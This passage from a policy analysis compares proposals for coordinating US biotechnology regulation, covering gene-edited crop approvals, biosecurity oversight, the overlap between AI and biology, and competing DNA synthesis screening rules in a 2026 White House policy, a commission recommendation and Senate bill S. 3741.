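Suppose a company uses gene editing to switch off the enzyme that browns a fruit's flesh, and leaves no foreign DNA in the tree. It would probably begin with Am I Regulated, an inquiry process that APHIS restarted in January 2025. If the company had used nothing from a plant pest, APHIS might well reply that its rules didn't apply, as it did for a non-browning mushroom in 2016. The company would then consult the FDA about food safety. This consultation is voluntary, but developers told NSCEB that it had become a requirement in practice, since nearly every biotech plant goes through it. The EPA would have no obvious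 role, because the trait doesn't control pests.

A second company uses an older technique, inserting the trait with a bacterium that causes plant disease. It would need APHIS's authorization for field trials and would then have to petition for "nonregulated status". To grant the petition, APHIS must find that the tree is unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than a comparable tree. The FDA consultation would take place during or after this process.

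Under the commission's full plan, both companies would start with one form on biotech.gov. The map for such fruit would list a lead agency, probably APHIS, which would draw on its reviews of the apple and the potato. The agency might exempt both trees. The FDA would ask for a consultation only if the change could plausibly affect safety, for instance by altering nutrients or toxins.

The second company would gain most, because APHIS would no longer treat the bacterium as a reason to regulate its tree. But this gain would come from a new statute or APHIS rule. If Congress passed only the initiative bill, both companies would get clearer guidance on the regulatory process and perhaps a shared form, but the reviews themselves could stay much the same. Either company might also have to wait for approval abroad before exporting the fruit.

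### What agencies have changed without the office

APHIS brought back its older procedures in stages between January and March 2025, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. In February 2026, it presented a proposed "Efficiency Rule" that would lighten those procedures by ending repeat reviews of the same product, offering relief when the EPA has already registered or permitted the product, and allowing multiyear permits. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that APHIS planned to publish an interim rule that year.

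In May, APHIS asked the public for broader ideas, including on whether engineered organisms pose materially different risks as plant pests (The Daily Intake, *USDA Requests Input on Regulation of Modified Organisms*, 2026). It also kept reviewing individual cases, and in August it cleared a blight-tolerant American chestnut, which the commission had cited as an example of long delay (Bergeson, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*, 2026). On November 9 it announced a new petition for an engineered corn (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026).

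The other agencies have also acted. The EPA published an explanation of how it uses earlier experience to assess the ecological risks of certain engineered plants. In April 2026, NSCEB welcomed FDA proposals to modernize clinical trials, and the health department proposed further changes in June. *HHS Proposes Clinical Trial Reform To Catch Chinese Biotech Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, calls the June proposal a significant step but argues that companies also need more certainty about regulation.

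Agencies can simplify a good deal without a White House office, but most of these changes concern one agency's own procedures. The office could help most with agreements between agencies. Developers still want more of them, and a 2011 agreement on sharing confidential information about engineered plants has expired.

### Objections

One objection is that the office would both promote the biotechnology industry and help regulate it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The coordination office would be less dangerous because it would not issue licenses and the agencies would keep their powers. Rozo, vice chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, also says that reform "is not about lowering standards". But the director would advise the president on competitiveness while negotiating how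 much data regulators should expect. The office's listed regulatory tasks are to ease burdens and clarify pathways. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the office to publish any regulator's objections to a proposed pathway.

Another worry is that budget officials would settle scientific disputes. OIRA's staff are mainly economists and policy analysts, who could reasonably decide whether the FDA or the EPA should regulate an engineered mosquito. But the commission's pathways also cover data requirements, and OIRA's staff would be poorly placed to decide questions such as how long a field trial should last. The bill's weaker wording reduces this risk, because OMB could only recommend changes to rules. It would be better for OIRA to choose the lead agency and for that agency's scientists to set the data requirements.

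The hardest dispute is over exemptions. The commission argues that risk comes from a product's novel characteristics, not from the use of biotechnology. Industry largely agrees. The European Union adopted streamlined approvals for gene-edited plants in June 2026, and seed and biotech companies called the decision a breakthrough (Davies, 2026, *EU passes gene editing regulation*). The decision shows that the idea has support outside the United States, but it is not evidence of safety.

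Scientists who favor risk-based review may still oppose reducing oversight quickly. *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), a comment the Weed Science Society of America posted on its website, urges APHIS to keep its risk-based oversight of engineered plants, insects and microbes. It opposes moving them under a different set of plant-pest rules until APHIS has a transparent, scientific framework for doing so, and it mentions public health, trade and public trust.

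Whether a product is "familiar" is also an imperfect guide to its risk. Conventional breeders produced the Lenape potato in the 1960s, and growers had to abandon it because it had too much of a natural toxin. The case supports the commission's view that the breeding method doesn't determine the risk, but it also shows that a change achievable by conventional means can be harmful. A non-browning trait that is safe in an apple may also act differently in an avocado, since browning enzymes may help some plants resist pests. The commission's staff partly address this problem by proposing tiers of review, with the closest scrutiny for novel products.

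The commission thinks regulators need stronger scientific evidence to justify simpler pathways (recommendation 2.1b). The Agriculture Department's research grants for this purpose total only $5–6 million a year and don't pay for the long field studies needed to judge environmental effects. The commission wants a larger research program and a National Academies study of safety, but it wouldn't delay the exemptions for either. Congress could begin by exempting traits and species for which regulators already have years of field data, then widen the exemptions as results come in.

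## Dividing work with AI, biosecurity and science policy bodies

AI can predict the shapes of proteins and help design new ones, which speeds up work on drugs, crops and industrial microbes. The same tools could help someone make a biological weapon. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter. Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), writing to OSTP director Michael Kratsios, quoted the open letter's warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to such weapons will erode.

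It is hard to say where biotechnology policy ends and AI policy begins. One department may hold the biological data that a protein-design model learns from, and another may set the standards for that data. A third may test the model for dangerous abilities, and a fourth may oversee the laboratory that uses it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialized biological AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate problems, with recommendations for each. A biotechnology coordination office could reasonably claim a role in all four.

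### Who does what in late 2026

OSTP sets much of the policy. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 gave it 90 days to replace the government's framework for screening DNA orders. Under the White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, OSTP was to bring agencies and DNA suppliers together to share information about suspicious customers. In November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up research by applying AI to federal scientific data. The order put the president's science adviser, then also OSTP's director, in charge of coordinating the agencies involved.

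The Commerce Department tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When the department gave the center that name in June 2025, replacing "AI Safety Institute", it said the center would evaluate models for national security risks, including biological ones. NIST also runs a program on the biosecurity of synthetic DNA.

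The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds most federal biomedical research. It and the Agriculture Department control who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and leads the Genesis Mission, whose priorities include biotechnology.

The newest body, an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", has the least certain role. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader ("Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...", Washington Examiner, October 2026). A November item from Newsroom America mentions a White House AI task force's recommendations on liability for cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the task force will also work on biosecurity.

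Congress may also give Homeland Security more duties. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) describes bills that would direct the department's cybersecurity agency to strengthen protection of biotechnology companies and genomic data.

NIST comes closest of these bodies to covering the overlap between AI and biology, because it has both the AI testing center and a growing role in DNA screening. But NIST is a standards agency and cannot settle disputes between cabinet departments.

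### What the commission assigned to others

The commission wanted other agencies to do parts of this work. NSCEB would have the Energy Department build a single portal for biological data, NIST set standards that make the data usable by AI, and the Interior Department sequence organisms on public lands. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would build a network of cloud laboratories, which are automated labs that scientists program and control remotely. While planning the network, NSF would only have to consult the coordination office, along with the Energy Department and NIST.

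The office would also have a limited part in the commission's two large research challenges. One would make biology predictable enough to engineer, at a cost of at least $5 billion over five years. A lead agency would run it and consult the office's director. The other would make biomanufacturing easier to scale up, and the director would coordinate its several lead agencies, look for duplicate research and assess progress.

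Recommendation 1.3a calls for another new body, the Office of Global Competition Analysis, which a bipartisan group of senators tried to create with a 2023 bill. This office would compare the United States with China and other rivals in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, and keep a library of data and past exercises to help agencies forecast technology. Its work would overlap with that of the coordination office, which would assess what emerging biotechnologies mean for national security. The commission does not explain how the two would divide the work.

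The biggest job the commission assigned elsewhere is biosecurity. NSCEB complains that several agencies inspect the same laboratories on different schedules and ask the same questions. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on DNA screening, and many of the agencies responsible see biosecurity as peripheral to their missions. Under recommendation 4.4a, Congress would direct the executive branch to fix this. The commission offers a new entity as "one solution" and calls the Commerce Department the logical place for it. The entity would have five responsibilities:

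- identify emerging risks and weaknesses in oversight, partly through a no-fault reporting system
- fund research on biosecurity and biosafety tools
- develop best practices and encourage their use
- consolidate and oversee policies, including DNA screening, controls on dangerous pathogens and a licensing system for high-containment laboratories
- work with other countries on standards and information sharing

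The entity could "work closely" with the coordination office, but the commission gives the office no authority over it. This division is sensible, since an office of about 25 people could not inspect laboratories. Placing the entity in Commerce is more debatable, because the commission likes the department partly for its culture of promoting innovation, yet wants the entity to license laboratories and enforce rules. Commerce has experience enforcing export controls, but most of the government's specialists in dangerous pathogens work for HHS and the Agriculture Department.

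### Biosecurity in two bills

The initiative bill follows this division only loosely. It would have the coordination office develop strategies on biosafety and biosecurity and coordinate the assessment and mitigation of threats from research. The office would not write binding rules, conduct tests or issue licenses. Similarly, on AI, it would propose research involving both AI and biotechnology and coordinate data standards. The bill does not create the Commerce entity. It also leaves OSTP off its list of participating agencies, although the director could add it.

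In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced a more specific bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). Under the bill, Commerce would write binding rules on DNA screening within a year, and NIST would set up a "governance sandbox" to test biosecurity tools and oversight methods. OSTP would have 90 days to assess the whole system of federal biosecurity oversight and write a plan to improve it.

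Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, call the bill a first practical step and say that recommendation 4.4a partly inspired it. The bill would require OSTP to tell Congress which powers the government should consolidate and whether that calls for a new body, but it would not create the commission's proposed entity. The text describes DNA screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a comprehensive strategy.

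S. 3741 does not mention the coordination office, and the two bills would give overlapping biosecurity work to different White House offices. If both became law on the same day, OSTP would have to finish its biosecurity plan by day 90 and start carrying it out within another 90 days. The president would have until day 180 to establish the coordination office, whose duties would include developing biosecurity strategies. The new director could inherit a plan that OSTP had already written and begun to implement. Congress could avoid this by stating which office leads on biosecurity and requiring the other to follow its plan.

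Members of Congress are still studying the subject. A House Science subcommittee held a hearing titled *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* on September 16, 2026. Its three witnesses came from the American Enterprise Institute, the Hoover Institution and Johns Hopkins University, and none represented an agency that would have to share the work.

### One DNA order under three systems

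Suppose a start-up uses an AI model to design an enzyme and orders the DNA that encodes it. Screening software can compare the order with known dangerous sequences, but an AI-designed sequence may not closely resemble any of them. Someone has to decide what counts as dangerous, test whether the software can recognize it, and punish those who skip screening.

Today the answer depends on who pays for the start-up's research. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through NIST-verified screening. NIST also maintains the list and the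 algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains that HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the Agriculture Department. Federal authorities such as the FBI receive reports of flagged orders, and a violator can lose federal funding for up to five years.

If the start-up has only private money, the policy does not apply to it. Its supplier may screen the order anyway, but does not have to.

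Under recommendation 4.4a, the new Commerce entity would enforce screening and could fund machine-learning tools for assessing unfamiliar sequences. The commission does not say which buyers the rules would cover, though it criticizes the earlier framework for applying only to federal research.

S. 3741 would bind any supplier that sells to people in the United States, so the start-up's funding would not matter. The Commerce Department would keep the list of dangerous sequences. NIST would develop ways to decide whether a novel sequence belongs on it, and build prototype models that predict a sequence's function. The attorney general could sue suppliers that broke the rules, seeking up to $750,000 from a company.

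| | November 2026 policy | Recommendation 4.4a | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Not specified | All suppliers and equipment makers selling to people in the US |
| Who sets the rules | White House, with standards from NIST | New entity | Commerce |
| Who judges AI-designed sequences | NIST | New entity, with tools it funds | Commerce, with advice from NIST |
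| Who enforces | Agencies, through funding | New entity, working with the FBI and Homeland Security | Attorney general, in court |
| Coordination office's part | None | Works with the entity | None |

The November policy is a clear improvement on the 2024 OSTP framework, which also tied screening to research funding but let suppliers vouch for their own compliance. Experts still see gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on a *Science* article, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who worries that a buyer could divide a dangerous order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, one of the September witnesses, points out that the policy does not cover DNA-printing machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money for so much work so quickly.

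S. 3741 would address the first problem with a system for detecting orders split across suppliers. It would do little about machines that laboratories already own, and it authorizes no money for NIST. It would leave out sales by American suppliers to customers abroad, which NTI wants Congress to cover, but it would bind foreign companies that sell to Americans. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that such conditions on access to the US market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty.

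The House has two competing approaches to DNA synthesis security. H.R. 10197 went to the Energy and Commerce Committee when it was introduced in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with S. 3741 and pass the result early in 2027. A third bill, H.R. 3029, would instead support voluntary standards, which the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". Voluntary standards would spare careful companies some paperwork, but careless competitors could still undercut those companies.

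In all three systems, the important choice is which agency writes and enforces the rules. A coordination office could help NIST, HHS and the FBI agree on procedures, but the start-up's supplier would answer to those agencies, not the office.

### What has gone ahead without the office

The AI Action Plan's three main biosecurity proposals were mandatory screening by suppliers to federally funded institutions, sharing information on suspicious DNA customers, and testing of AI models for national security risks by CAISI and other bodies. NSCEB called the plan a "critical step" for combining AI and biotechnology. The November screening policy carries out the first proposal, although the White House issued it 15 months after the deadline in the May 2025 order.

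That delay happened even though a White House office was already in charge and had a presidential deadline. It is hard to see what power a second White House office would have used to speed up the work, though supporters of the proposed office could cite the delay as proof that biotechnology needs a full-time coordinator.

NSF has also acted on the commission's idea for cloud laboratories. It announced a $400 million national network of laboratories that AI can program, according to the August 2026 NSCEB newsletter. The announcement describes the network as aligned with the Genesis Mission, so the push to coordinate this part of biotechnology came at least partly from an AI program. That may suit researchers who want data for AI models, but it could suit others less well if the laboratories favor experiments that produce large datasets over those that answer a farmer's or a doctor's question.

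Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs seem to have similar priorities. The five bills they endorsed in 2026 are S. 3741, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, the Web of Biological Data Act, America's Living Library Act and the SCALE Biology Act. They did not endorse the initiative bill, which suggests that they care more about data, screening and manufacturing than about who coordinates them, though it does not show that they oppose the office.

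These examples weaken the claim that progress depends on the office, but they do not undermine its main purpose. The commission always meant other agencies to run the laboratories and enforce the screening rules, and the office would be useful for work that no single agency can do.

### Four ways to divide the work

The commission, the bill's sponsors and the industry group BIO want a separate White House office for biotechnology. The office's best feature is its breadth, because the director could consider crops, medicines, trade and military materials together and would not have to drop them whenever AI dominated the news. But the office would join disputes that already involve OSTP, NIST and the AI task force, and it would have no power over those bodies, so it might spend its first years negotiating its own role.

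The most obvious alternative is to strengthen OSTP. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that OSTP set up the coordination office, and S. 3741 would put OSTP in charge of the federal biosecurity plan. OSTP already works on AI, research and DNA screening, so it can consider them together, and Congress would not have to create a rival to it. But the late screening policy suggests a risk in relying on OSTP. Its director advises the president on every field of science, and biotechnology could easily become a lower priority. OSTP also has little influence over product approvals, which matter more than research policy to many biotechnology companies.

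Congress could also create one body for both AI and biotechnology. None of the sources discussed here advocates this, although the commission's proposed analysis office would study both fields. A joint body could track a risk from the AI model to the DNA order without handing it to another office. But most biotechnology policy has little to do with AI. A joint body would not help resolve a dispute over field trials for an engineered tree, for example. AI also attracts far more money and political attention, so biotechnology would probably be neglected.

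The last option is to give a single department the lead. For biosecurity, the commission suggests Commerce, and NTI wants Commerce to write the screening rules and NIST to test the screeners. A department can issue regulations, hire inspectors and defend its decisions in court, and a small White House office does none of these well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the present system is structurally unable to detect and respond to some kinds of threat, which strengthens the case for putting one institution in charge. The main danger is that Commerce would regulate too leniently an industry it also promotes. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, among the risks of screening policy.

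Another option is to extend a department's lead from biosecurity to all of biotechnology, though no one named here advocates it. This would be much harder to make work, because HHS and the Agriculture Department would have little reason to accept direction from Commerce on medicines or crops, and they would take their disagreements to the White House anyway.
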